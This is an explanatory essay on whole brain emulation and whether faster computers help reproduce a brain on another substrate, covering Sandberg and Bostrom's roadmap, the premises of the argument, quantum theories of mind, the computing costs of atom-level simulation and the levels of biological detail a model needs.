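# Whole brain emulation and whether faster computers help to reproduce the brain's workings on another substrate

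## The claim and the premises it rests on

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to build a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects closely enough to behave as the brain would. Outside the technical literature, people usually call it "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford, gave the idea its standard technical form. So far, nothing beyond proofs of concept exists for humans and other mammals.

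Much of the optimism about whole brain emulation draws on the history of computing. The argument is that a brain is a physical system, computers can calculate what physical systems do, and computers keep getting faster. Each new generation of machines should therefore make it easier to reproduce a brain's workings on another substrate, or physical material, which in practice means silicon chips. The argument has force, but it combines several claims, and most of them are about biology or philosophy, so their truth doesn't depend on whether computers improve.

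### The parts of a brain

Neurons are the cells that do most of a brain's signalling. A neuron collects signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal down a long thin fibre called an axon. That signal is usually a spike, a brief pulse of voltage. Spikes come from ion channels, proteins in the cell's outer membrane that open and shut to let electrically charged atoms in and out. When enough channels open together, the voltage across the membrane jumps and falls back, and the jump travels along the axon. The axon's far end meets another neuron at a junction called a synapse, where the spike typically releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to spike.

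Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Neuroscientists call this change plasticity, and the best guess is that it stores most of an animal's memory. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemicals that mainly alter how readily many neurons respond at once, rather than carry a message from one cell to the next.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. It is usually made with electron microscopy, which captures little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strong a synapse is or how excitable a cell is, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field since the roadmap.

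A human brain fills about 1,500 cubic centimetres and holds a little under 100 billion neurons, connected by roughly 100 trillion synapses. Elephants have more neurons, an estimated 257 billion, so much of a brain's ability must depend on how its neurons connect and what each one does.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces how its processor and memory handle stored information, but not the electronics underneath. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description.

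They also give a stricter version. Let a system have a state x that changes at each time step by a rule f, under the influence of inputs I, and let a second rule g turn the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X, a rule F that updates the state, and a rule G that produces outputs from it. The model simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system only if its states also match the system's one-to-one and, under that matching, F is the same rule as the system's f. This extra condition excludes a model that produces the right outputs only because of how G is designed, while its internal process differs from the system's.

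Taken literally, this is too strict for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference in starting state grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model then does something the original might have done, which is all that could be expected from running the original again.

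Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from the statistical patterns of existing text. A model trained on one person's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it is a simulation, because it has learned patterns in the writing and not the brain processes that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A faster computer would not fix this, because the diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain, and more computation cannot recover the missing information.

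Both definitions depend on the chosen level of detail, so the same model might emulate a brain at the level of spikes but not at the level of proteins. To limit how loosely the word "emulation" is used, Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for what they call a minimal brain emulation. These cover such things as the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, plasticity, neuromodulation and time resolution. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. A model that meets the minimum requirements is still only a candidate, and how well it predicts the biological brain is measured separately.

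The roadmap grades success as well, on a scale that starts well short of emulation and ends well beyond neuroscience.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of the whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list joined, so that the database maps the objects in one brain |
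| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model that shows basic activity typical of the species, such as waking or slow-wave sleep |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to that of one particular brain than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role such as a job; at the limit, people familiar with the original cannot tell the two apart |
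| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person |

The parts list, the scan and the database are milestones rather than emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the three criteria at level 6 as poorly understood and hard to test, so they include them only for completeness and focus on levels 1 to 5. The test of level 5 for animals is that someone who knows the animal should be able to recognise it in the model.

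A system might meet a higher level on the scale without meeting every lower one. A good enough successor to the diary model might do an office job, and so meet much of 6a, without having the sleeping and waking states that level 3 requires. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not obvious how the level 6 criteria relate to one another or how far they follow from levels 4 and 5. "Reproducing a brain" therefore means little unless the level is specified, and evidence for one level can provide almost no support for another.

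### Copying a brain and rebuilding its principles

"Reproducing the brain's operating principles" has another ambiguity, which matters more for the question of faster computers. It can mean copying one brain part by part, or working out the general principles brains operate by and building something new that uses them.

Copying a brain needs data about that brain and local rules for how a neuron or synapse of a given type changes from one moment to the next, given its present state and the signals that reach it. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that it needs little else. If brains bind ideas together by having groups of neurons fire in rhythm, a correct model of the neurons and their connections will fall into the same rhythm, whether or not its builders knew that rhythms mattered. On this view, a team could know every component and interaction in a brain, run the copy successfully, and still not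 see how the brain produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that somebody must understand enough to tell which data are relevant.

Rebuilding needs a theory of the brain's organising principles, the general rules by which the parts together produce perception, learning and action. The position of any particular synapse in anyone's head matters only as evidence for those principles. Furber, Temple and Brown propose work of this sort in *High-Performance Computing for Systems of Spiking Neurons*. They want a systematic way to use spiking neurons as components for useful functions, with a design informed but not dictated by the structures that neuroscientists observe. No one knows how many principles there are. *Models of Innate Neural Attractors and Their Applications for Neural Information Processing* mentions a hope that the number of basic circuit principles is large but not huge,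 say under a thousand, so that researchers could find them one by one.

A working copy has the memories and habits of the brain it came from, whereas a rebuilt brain has nobody's memories and would have to learn, as a child does. A rebuilt brain might reach something like level 4 on the roadmap's scale, but by definition it can't reach level 5.

Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, described two scenarios for reproducing the brain's workings on another substrate, neither of which was close at the time. In the first, scanning parts of a brain would reveal the pattern of connections in each region, and engineers would design artificial networks on the same pattern. The exact position of each nerve fibre would not matter much. In the second, which he thought harder, a scanner would map every neuron and synapse of one person, and a computer would re-create the brain,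 including the contents of its memory. As a small example of designing from biology, he cited an artificial retina chip from Synaptics, whose layout followed the neural organisation of the human retina.

Copying a brain could take much more computing power than building a program that does the same job. A copy has to run every part at whatever level of detail the biology demands, while a builder who understands what a patch of tissue accomplishes can replace it with a short program that accomplishes the same. One of the best-known estimates of the brain's computing power depends on this kind of replacement. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) put the requirement at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. Spread over 100 billion neurons, that gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, and a real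 neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time. Moravec says this is probably too little to simulate an actual neuron. His figure is for very efficient programs that imitate what assemblies of about a thousand neurons do together, so it is not an estimate of the computing power needed for a copy.

Better understanding reduces the computing needed, and more computing can to some extent replace understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom find the same tradeoff when they compare levels of description. Models of whole brain regions need a great deal of theory and comparatively little arithmetic, while models that go down to molecules rest on better-understood mechanics but need vastly more arithmetic. This seems to me the best methodological case for the claim about faster computers, because a faster machine lets researchers build an emulation with less theory. They still have to collect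 the data, and finer models need more of it.

### How the claim developed

The idea that a brain and a computer are the same sort of device goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that a neuron is a simple logic unit that outputs 1 when it receives enough stimulation and 0 otherwise. As Leugering (2024) recounts in *Neuromorphic engineering*, enough of these units with the right connections could solve exactly the same problems as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). If neurons were only logic units, much of the difference between an early computer and a brain would be size and speed.

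Researchers already disagreed in the early 1970s about whether speed was what computers lacked. Hans Moravec, then a student working on robot vision, found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even basic stereoscopic vision in real time, and concluded that doing the work of a whole nervous system was even further out of reach. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". This is Moravec's own account, from *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

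In the 1990s, Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. His benchmark, the Ricoh RN100 neural computer, performed 128 million a second, about 150 million times fewer. He then applied Moore's law, the trend for computers of a given price to double in power about every eighteen months. Because parallel machines gain both more elements and faster ones, he expected them to improve a thousandfold every seven and a half years, and a personal machine to match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019. He did not think this would be enough. He wrote that the organisation of the hardware matters at least as much as its capacity, and that the machine would still have to learn.

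Moravec based his own figure on the retina, which neuroscientists understand better than most neural tissue. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS to do what a retina does, and the brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. He also argued more broadly that the performance of AI programs improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. The economist Robin Hanson challenged this in an exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' journal (1998). He asked whether, if progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's machine, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed it up. Almost nobody would say yes, and it is hard to say no without granting that ideas are scarce too.

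In the abstract of *Neural systems engineering*, the computer engineers Furber and Temple (2006) judged that knowledge of the brain's operational principles was far from complete, so attempts at emulation had to fill the gaps with assumption and guesswork. They also judged that Moore's law was closing the hardware gap, and that machines with the potential to emulate a brain were a decade or so away. In the later *Brain-inspired computing*, Furber still called the brain's inner workings largely a mystery, while the exponential progress he had counted on was slowing.

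Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap replaced a single number for the brain's computing power with a range of levels of detail, each with different demands, and a list of testable assumptions. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, then used emulation in a philosophical argument that artificial intelligence of at least human level will arrive. His premises are that the human brain is a machine, that humans will have the capacity to emulate this machine, and that if they emulate it, there will be such an intelligence. He supports the second by saying that microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes, and that any machine can be emulated by simulating its microphysics.

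Faster computers are not part of those three steps. Chalmers distrusts forecasts of AI that extrapolate hardware trends, because he thinks the bottleneck is software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms when he wrote. This objection applies more to rebuilding a brain than to copying one, because a copy would already contain the brain's own algorithms. He adds that, past a certain point, better emulation would make the copy more accurate but not more intelligent, although an emulated brain might think faster on faster hardware.

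Much of the hardware that the early forecasts called for now exists. Zanichelli and colleagues report feasibility runs at close to the scale of the human brain, using simplified biophysics on large clusters of graphics processors. These runs did not produce an emulated person, which counts against the view that speed was the only thing missing. Speed may still matter, because more computing power might let researchers remove the simplifications.

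### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument from faster computers to a reproduced brain needs five premises.

1. Science already has the laws that govern the brain, and a computer can work out what follows from them.
2. Some level of description coarser than individual atoms is enough.
3. Researchers can find out what they need to know at that level.
4. Computing power is one of the things in short supply.
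5. The same organisation in another material gives the same result.

Most of these have a counterpart among the assumptions that Sandberg and Bostrom list. They fail in different ways, and the damage differs too.

Premise 1 would be false if the brain relied on a process that no computer can calculate, as the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose believes. He argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that human thought is not computable, and he proposes that quantum processes in the brain supply the uncomputable part. If he is right, digital emulation is impossible at any speed, unless, as the roadmap allows, the uncomputable part makes no difference to behaviour. Chalmers points out that if the brain exploits an exotic physical process, engineers could still in principle build an artificial brain that exploits it too, though it would not be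 an ordinary computer. A milder failure would occur if the laws were computable but science had some of them wrong, since a faster computer would run the emulation sooner without correcting its errors.

Premise 2 depends on scale separation, the condition in which large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking every small-scale event. Sandberg and Bostrom write that whole brain emulation would be shown to be infeasible if someone demonstrated that no level of the brain allows this. Useful models of particular circuits might still be possible. Simulating every particle would presumably still work in principle, but it would require the most computing power, and enough would be least likely to be available. The premise also raises the question of how much of the body to model. The roadmap assumes that the brain and some parts of the body are enough, without every organ.

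If premise 3 fails, the computer has a model to run but no reliable values to put in it. This is a bigger problem for copying a particular brain, which requires details of nearly all its neurons, than for rebuilding general principles, which can be learned from samples of many brains with most of the detail thrown away. The premise could fail because the scan is inadequate, or because nobody can tell how strongly a synapse acts from its appearance, even in a perfect scan.

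Premise 5 is substrate independence, the thesis that what matters about a mind is how its parts are organised and not what they are made of. How much it would matter if this premise were false depends on the result one wants. Sandberg and Bostrom think that everything up to level 6a, the copy that can do a person's job, needs no strong metaphysical assumptions. Level 6b, the conscious copy, assumes that the same mental state can occur in different physical systems. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that even a successful emulation of a brain might have no mind. If they are right, a hospital could still test drugs on the emulation, but a person who hoped to survive as one would not survive.

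Premise 4 is the only one of the five about computers, and the only one whose truth can change from one decade to the next without any change in the brain or in philosophy. It was plainly true in Moravec's laboratory in the 1970s. It would be false if no practical machine could ever be powerful enough, because faster computers would then bring the goal nearer without anyone reaching it. It would also be false if machines were already fast enough, because a faster one would be no use until there was a scan or a theory. "Faster" may also need to cover more than processing speed. For models the size of a mammal's brain, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the speed of the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing power.

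## Known physics and chemistry: whether a computer could reproduce a brain in principle

Premise 1 is that the brain's laws are known and computable. The usual argument for it is that a brain consists of ordinary atoms at about 37 °C, physicists know the laws for such atoms, and a computer can calculate the consequences of those laws to any useful accuracy. Hardly anyone disputes the laws, and most of the disagreement is about what a computer could achieve by using them.

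*The Theory of Everything* (Laughlin and Pines, 2000) gives the relevant law as the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, applied to a collection of electrons and atomic nuclei. It needs only a few measured numbers: the charge and mass of the electron, the charges and masses of the nuclei, and Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. The equation leaves out nuclear reactions and gravity, but Laughlin and Pines think that once light is included, it covers practically everything on a human scale, including people. They base this on single atoms and small molecules, for which physicists have solved the equation accurately and found that the answers match experiment in minute detail.

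Nobody has checked the equation against a whole brain, so living tissue could still depart from it. That would require electrons and nuclei to behave differently in a brain than in a test tube. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions the general assumption that large-scale facts always depend on small-scale ones, but mainly at distances far smaller than an atom. It accepts that the assumption has worked down to atoms and somewhat below, and an emulation would never need to model anything smaller.

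### The physical Church-Turing thesis

The original Church-Turing thesis, from 1936, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. The physical Church-Turing thesis is the much broader claim that a Turing machine can compute any function that any physical system can compute. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* warns that people often confuse the two. The confusion matters because the strong evidence for the original thesis is about rule-following, and gives little support to claims about what physical systems in general can do.

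Only physics can settle the broader claim. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary "Zeno machine", which does one operation in half a second, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth, and so on. After one second it has done infinitely many operations, and it can compute functions that no Turing machine can. Such a machine involves no mathematical contradiction, so if nobody can build one, the reason is physical.

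Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish several versions of the physical Church–Turing thesis, including a modest one that covers only physical systems that compute and a bold one that covers physical systems in general. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, defends the modest version. Sandberg and Bostrom reason that if a brain's activity is a function that the brain physically computes, then a Turing machine should be able to compute it too. The modest version is enough for this argument if brains do compute. An argument that doesn't depend on brains computing needs the bold version.

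The evidence for either version is the great variety of physical systems that computational physicists have already simulated. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) cites this record and reports a suggestion to adopt the thesis as an axiom of physics. The precedent is the second law of thermodynamics, which came from repeated failures to build perpetual motion machines. For brain emulation, it is enough that a computer can approximate any physical process as closely as one wants. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) contrasts this claim with the physicist David Deutsch's stronger principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system perfectly.

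Neither claim limits how long a computation may take. A Turing machine has unlimited memory and time, so a calculation that would take billions of years still counts as computable. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the thesis, even if true, doesn't show that emulating a brain is feasible. An "extended" thesis does concern efficiency. *Computing over the Reals* defines it as the claim that if a physical system computes something in time T, a Turing machine needs at most T<sup>c</sup>, for some constant c. Even this allows a large slowdown. If c is 2, a process of 10<sup>15</sup> steps could take the machine 10<sup>30</sup>. Quantum computers, which exploit quantum states to solve certain problems much faster, may also be counterexamples to the extended thesis. The claim about faster computers is about feasibility, so the physical Church-Turing thesis does little to support it beyond implying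 that emulation isn't impossible in principle.

### Chaos and noise

In a chaotic system, a small error grows roughly exponentially. Suppose that the mismatch between a brain and its copy grew tenfold every tenth of a second (an invented rate). A model accurate to 16 decimal places would track the original for 1.6 seconds, and doubling the number of decimal places would add only another 1.6 seconds. More computing power therefore does little to prolong the match in a chaotic system. The brain also amplifies some small events. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which stimulating one neuron influenced an animal's sensory decisions.

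The roadmap's softer standard, that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise, avoids most of this problem. *Computing over the Reals* describes a coin toss as virtually impossible to simulate numerically, because the result depends so delicately on how the toss begins. That is true of predicting a particular toss, but a program that gives heads half the time reproduces everything about the coin that matters to a gambler. Likewise, an emulation could meet the softer standard without predicting what the original person will say on a particular day.

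The same standard also addresses a common objection about analogue signals. Voltages in a brain vary continuously, whereas a digital computer stores them in steps, and a machine that could exploit infinitely precise quantities might compute things that no Turing machine can. Noise seems to rule this out, because it swamps all but the first few digits. A spike takes a neuron's membrane from about −70 to +30 millivolts, and sixteen bits divide that range into 65,536 steps of about 1.5 microvolts. Sandberg and Bostrom put the background noise in recordings of the brain's electrical field at tens of microvolts. Those recordings don't measure the voltage across a single membrane, but they suggest that there is little precision to preserve.

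Some of the brain's noise may be useful. So few molecules take part in certain events at synapses that a chance collision can determine whether a chemical chain reaction starts. A computer can imitate this randomness with a program whose output looks random (a pseudorandom number generator) or with a device that draws true randomness from a quantum process. The imitation would fail only if the noise carried a hidden pattern that mattered, and Sandberg and Bostrom know of no evidence that it does.

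The softer standard has a gap because a consistent error accumulates, while random noise tends to cancel out over time. If a quantity adds up small changes, then after n steps random noise of size s has moved it by about s√n, while a constant bias of size b has moved it by bn. After a million steps, or about 17 minutes at one step per millisecond, a bias a thousand times smaller than the noise has moved the quantity just as far. Voltages recover quickly, so they are fairly safe. Synaptic strengths change slowly and last for years, so a tiny bias in the rule for changing them could turn the copy into a different person even though every step looked accurate. An emulation needs errors that are unbiased as well as small, or mechanisms like the brain's own for pulling drifting quantities back into range.

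### Quantum theories of mind

Penrose makes the best-known argument that the brain does something that cannot be computed. Suppose that some program F captured every method mathematicians use to establish truths. If F is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem there is a true statement G that F cannot prove. Mathematicians who follow Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, so F did not capture all their methods. The same argument applies to any other program, and Penrose concludes that mathematical insight is not computation.

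The weak step is the claim that mathematicians can see that G is true. They can see only that if F is consistent, then G is true. A program that captured a real mathematician's thinking would be enormous, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it was consistent. It probably wouldn't be, because mathematicians make mistakes. An emulated mathematician, like the original, could follow Gödel's argument for small formal systems but couldn't apply it to the program that captured their own thinking.

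Even if Penrose's logic worked, he would still need a physical process to do the uncomputable part, and standard quantum mechanics doesn't provide one. A quantum computer is faster than an ordinary computer at some tasks, but it computes the same functions. Penrose therefore appeals to new physics, in which gravity makes quantum superpositions collapse in a way that no program can calculate. A superposition is a state that combines two alternatives, such as an ion being inside a cell and outside it, and collapse leaves only one of them. Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff propose that this happens in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape.

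For this to work, a superposition has to survive long enough to affect thought. Collisions with surrounding particles destroy superpositions by carrying off information about which alternative is the case, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long this takes. He first considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane 8 nanometres thick, so in the superposition about a million ions are on both sides at once. A collision with another ion or a water molecule determines an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, far less than the thickness of the membrane, so one collision involving any of the million ions is enough to destroy the superposition. The first collision happens after about 10<sup>-20</sup> seconds.

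For microtubules, Tegmark used the proponents' own model, in which a kink of electric charge travels along the tube. He generously ignored collisions with water and calculated only the pull of the nearest ion outside the tube. That alone destroys the superposition in about 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, which is more than ten orders of magnitude longer. Changing the assumptions doesn't close this gap. Even an imaginary neuron that fired by moving a single ion would lose its superposition in 10<sup>-14</sup> seconds.

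The replies to Tegmark defend much less than the original theory claimed. Hameroff and others have argued that some mechanism might shield superpositions in the brain. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, agree with Tegmark that the Penrose-Hameroff theory is incompatible with decoherence, but they object that he worked out only particular cases and so hasn't refuted every quantum account of the brain. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, a reply with the same title as Tegmark's paper, accepts that decoherence wipes out the effects that quantum computers rely on, and defends a different theory in which the mind acts on the brain while decoherence continues. These replies make fair points about the scope of Tegmark's calculation, but they give no evidence that brains do anything uncomputable.

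It would take strong experimental evidence to show that a computer could not reproduce a brain even in principle. A finding that microtubules matter for consciousness, or that anaesthetics act on them, would be compatible with classical chemistry. A finding that microtubules hold superpositions for milliseconds would be strong evidence against Tegmark's estimate, but it would show only that an emulation might need a quantum computer. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that if each of the brain's roughly 10<sup>16</sup> microtubules held one quantum bit, an ordinary computer would need 2 to the power of 10<sup>16</sup> bits to keep track of them, which is infeasible. If the quantum effects stayed within each cell, an emulation would need 10<sup>11</sup> linked quantum computers of 130,000 quantum bits each. This would make emulation far less feasible, but the brain would still be computable. It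 may be impossible to test directly whether the brain is uncomputable, because for any finite list of results there is a program that can print it.

### Simulating every atom

Suppose, then, that ordinary physics and chemistry are enough. The most literal way to use them is molecular dynamics, in which a program calculates the forces on every atom, moves each one slightly, and repeats. A human brain has about 10<sup>26</sup> atoms. The steps have to be shorter than the fastest vibrations of chemical bonds, so take 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10<sup>-15</sup> seconds), which makes 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> steps for each second of brain time. Allow 1,000 arithmetic operations per atom per step. In floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, running the brain at its natural speed takes:

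10<sup>26</sup> × 1,000 × 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s

Sandberg and Bostrom get a similar figure, 10<sup>43</sup>, by counting molecules instead of atoms. A supercomputer that does 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s is too slow by a factor of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or about 85 doublings. At one doubling every two years, closing that gap would take about 170 years. Even if we accepted a year of computing for each second of brain time, the gap would be about 60 doublings, or 120 years.

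Those dates assume that the doublings continue, but heat may prevent that. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules of heat, a limit known as Landauer's principle. Even if each operation erased only one bit, 5 × 10<sup>43</sup> operations a second would release at least 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> watts, several billion times the power that humanity uses. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory get around the limit, but a forecast that depends on them is no longer an extrapolation from Moore's law.

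All of this would give only an approximation. Molecular dynamics normally treats atoms as small balls, with forces that chemists have fitted to experiments and to smaller quantum calculations. Solving the Schrödinger equation itself is far harder. Laughlin and Pines point out that if describing one particle takes N numbers, describing k particles takes N<sup>k</sup>. With a coarse grid of 1,000 points for each particle, ten particles need 10<sup>30</sup> numbers, and a single water molecule already has ten electrons. They conclude that no computer will ever solve the equation accurately for more than about ten particles. This is too strong a claim about all possible computers, since a quantum computer could hold such a state in a number of quantum bits proportional to the number of particles. Ordinary computers cannot solve the equation exactly for anything the size of a cell, so the useful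 results come from approximations.

A molecular dynamics simulation also needs the position and velocity of every atom at one moment, which a faster computer would not provide. Storing this data would take about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> bytes by Sandberg and Bostrom's count of molecules, and measuring it would be even harder. The scanning methods they consider most practical start by freezing the tissue or fixing it with chemicals, which stops the motion that needs to be measured. Quantum mechanics also limits how precisely a particle's position and velocity can be measured together. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that for a simulation at the quantum level, this limit on scanning may be a bigger obstacle than computing hardware.

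A simulation could start from measurements of the larger structures and fill in the rest at random, with water molecules and ions placed and moving as they typically would at body temperature. This is reasonable if the exact arrangement of the water doesn't affect what the brain does, but in that case much of the atomic detail is unnecessary and there is little reason to simulate every atom. The atom-by-atom calculation is best treated as an upper limit on the difficulty, and coarser models offer the more practical hope.

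### Basic laws and higher-level principles

Another objection accepts that the laws are right but denies that they explain very much. Philip Anderson, a physicist who worked on large collections of atoms, gave it its slogan in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different". He accepted that everything, including minds, obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. One of his examples was superconductivity, in which some cold metals carry current without resistance. Physicists had every basic law they needed about thirty years before anyone explained it.

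*Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* interprets Anderson as distinguishing between obeying the laws of physics and being determined by them. Amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, can come in left-handed and right-handed forms. The laws of physics make the two equally likely, yet living things overwhelmingly use one. That choice is consistent with the laws but not determined by them. The same is true of a brain's wiring, on a much larger scale. The Schrödinger equation permits many different wirings, and the one in a particular person's head depends on evolution, development and experience. Researchers can't calculate it from the laws alone, so they have to measure it.

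Laughlin and Pines go further, calling it "patently absurd" to predict the human brain's behaviour from the basic equation. They argue that some large-scale effects follow from "higher organizing principles" that would hold even if the underlying equation were different. For example, measurements on superconducting rings give a certain combination of fundamental constants very accurately, although the rings are messy and nobody can calculate their behaviour exactly from the equation. Laughlin and Pines think a physicist who had the equation but no experimental results could not work out the rules that govern such effects.

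*Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) takes the opposite view, that more is different "only because our computers will never be big enough". Whether the barrier is one of principle or of computer size matters less for emulation than it first appears to, because on either view nobody will deduce how brains think from the equation.

An emulation starts from the measured arrangement of one brain and calculates what happens next, a moment at a time, so nobody has to derive the brain's organising principles from physics. Programs that contain only the forces between particles can produce crystals from simple liquids without being given a rule for crystals. A brain's organising principles would likewise emerge without being programmed in, like the firing rhythms in Sandberg and Bostrom's example. So Anderson's argument, though a serious problem for rebuilding those principles from physics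 alone, is much less of a problem for copying a brain.

*Greater than the parts* describes a much stronger doctrine, strong emergentism, which holds that some high-level phenomena cannot be reduced to their parts even in principle. If this meant that atoms in a working brain moved differently from what the equation predicts, a simulation based on the equation would go wrong. Anderson made no such claim. Such a deviation would be a startling discovery in physics, and careful measurements on living neurons could in principle detect it.

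Of Laughlin and Pines's arguments, only the one about approximations bears on copying a brain. They say that approximation is an art that depends on experiment and is least reliable where experimental data are scarce. They put the function of proteins in the same "absurd" category as the behaviour of brains, and ion channels are proteins. A simulation of a synapse could therefore be trusted only as far as researchers had checked it against real synapses. A faster computer allows a better approximation only if researchers know which approximation is better, and they need measurements to know that.

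Their argument also contains some good news for emulation, because the effects they describe are insensitive to microscopic detail. For example, the way sound travels through a crystal depends on a few measurable properties of the solid, and a physicist who knows those can ignore the individual atoms. Laughlin and Pines raise the possibility that similar principles operate in biology, and *The middle way* (Laughlin, Pines and colleagues, 2000) considers whether some of them remain undiscovered. Finding such principles in the brain could remove most of the 85 doublings at once, but on Laughlin and Pines's account, finding them would take experiments.

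## How much biological detail must be copied

Premise 2 depends on the brain having scale separation, so that a model can ignore the smallest events. Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate this with examples from outside biology.

In a laser, a huge number of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but a physicist can calculate how the patterns of light, called modes, grow and decay using equations about the modes alone. A computer's logic is similarly independent of the exact currents in its circuits, because any voltage within a certain range counts as a 1. In turbulent water, however, large eddies break up into smaller ones, which in turn affect the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the smallest scale too.

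That conclusion is a little too strong. Engineers can't predict where each small eddy around an aircraft will go, but they can estimate the average drag using approximate formulas for the eddies. Similar approximations might work for a brain without clean scale separation, though they would be more useful for modelling a typical brain than for copying a particular one.

Emulation needs a cut-off below which biological details can be left out or replaced with random noise. A model might, for example, store one number for the strength of each synapse. If the way a real synapse changes also depends on how certain proteins are arranged inside it, two synapses of equal strength could change differently in response to the same signals. The model would represent both with the same number, so no update rule could be right for both. Random noise could stand in for the arrangement if it were random,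 but not if it recorded the synapse's past activity. Researchers could add the proteins to the model, but the same problem would return if the proteins depended in the same way on something smaller. If this continued at every smaller scale, only the atom-by-atom simulation would work, and that would require about 85 more doublings of computer speed.

Sandberg and Bostrom think a simple rule for a synapse's signals and strength might be able to replace its detailed chemistry. They also think a model might be able to track how much of a chemical is present without tracking each molecule. They think it less likely that a model could ignore single neurons and track only minicolumns, which are small groups of cells in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

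### Eleven levels of detail

The roadmap sorts possible models into eleven levels of detail, numbered from coarsest to finest and adapted from a list that John Fiala presented at the 2007 workshop. The roadmap's levels of success are a separate scale that describes what an emulation achieves.

| Levels of detail | What the model represents | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Mental functions, then brain regions, then populations of neurons | Connections between regions, and the average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
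| 4 | Networks of spiking neurons | The timing of spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | The electrical state of each neuron's parts | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6–7 | The cell's chemistry | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters, then of proteins, and the activity of genes |
| 8–9 | Protein complexes | How proteins join together, and where they sit inside the cell |
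| 10–11 | Single molecules, then quantum interactions | The position and random behaviour of each molecule, then quantum effects in and between molecules |

A level 1 model is an ordinary AI program that does what some part of the brain does without simulating neurons. The coarsest levels are better suited to reproducing the brain's working principles than to copying a person. Fiala thought capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4.

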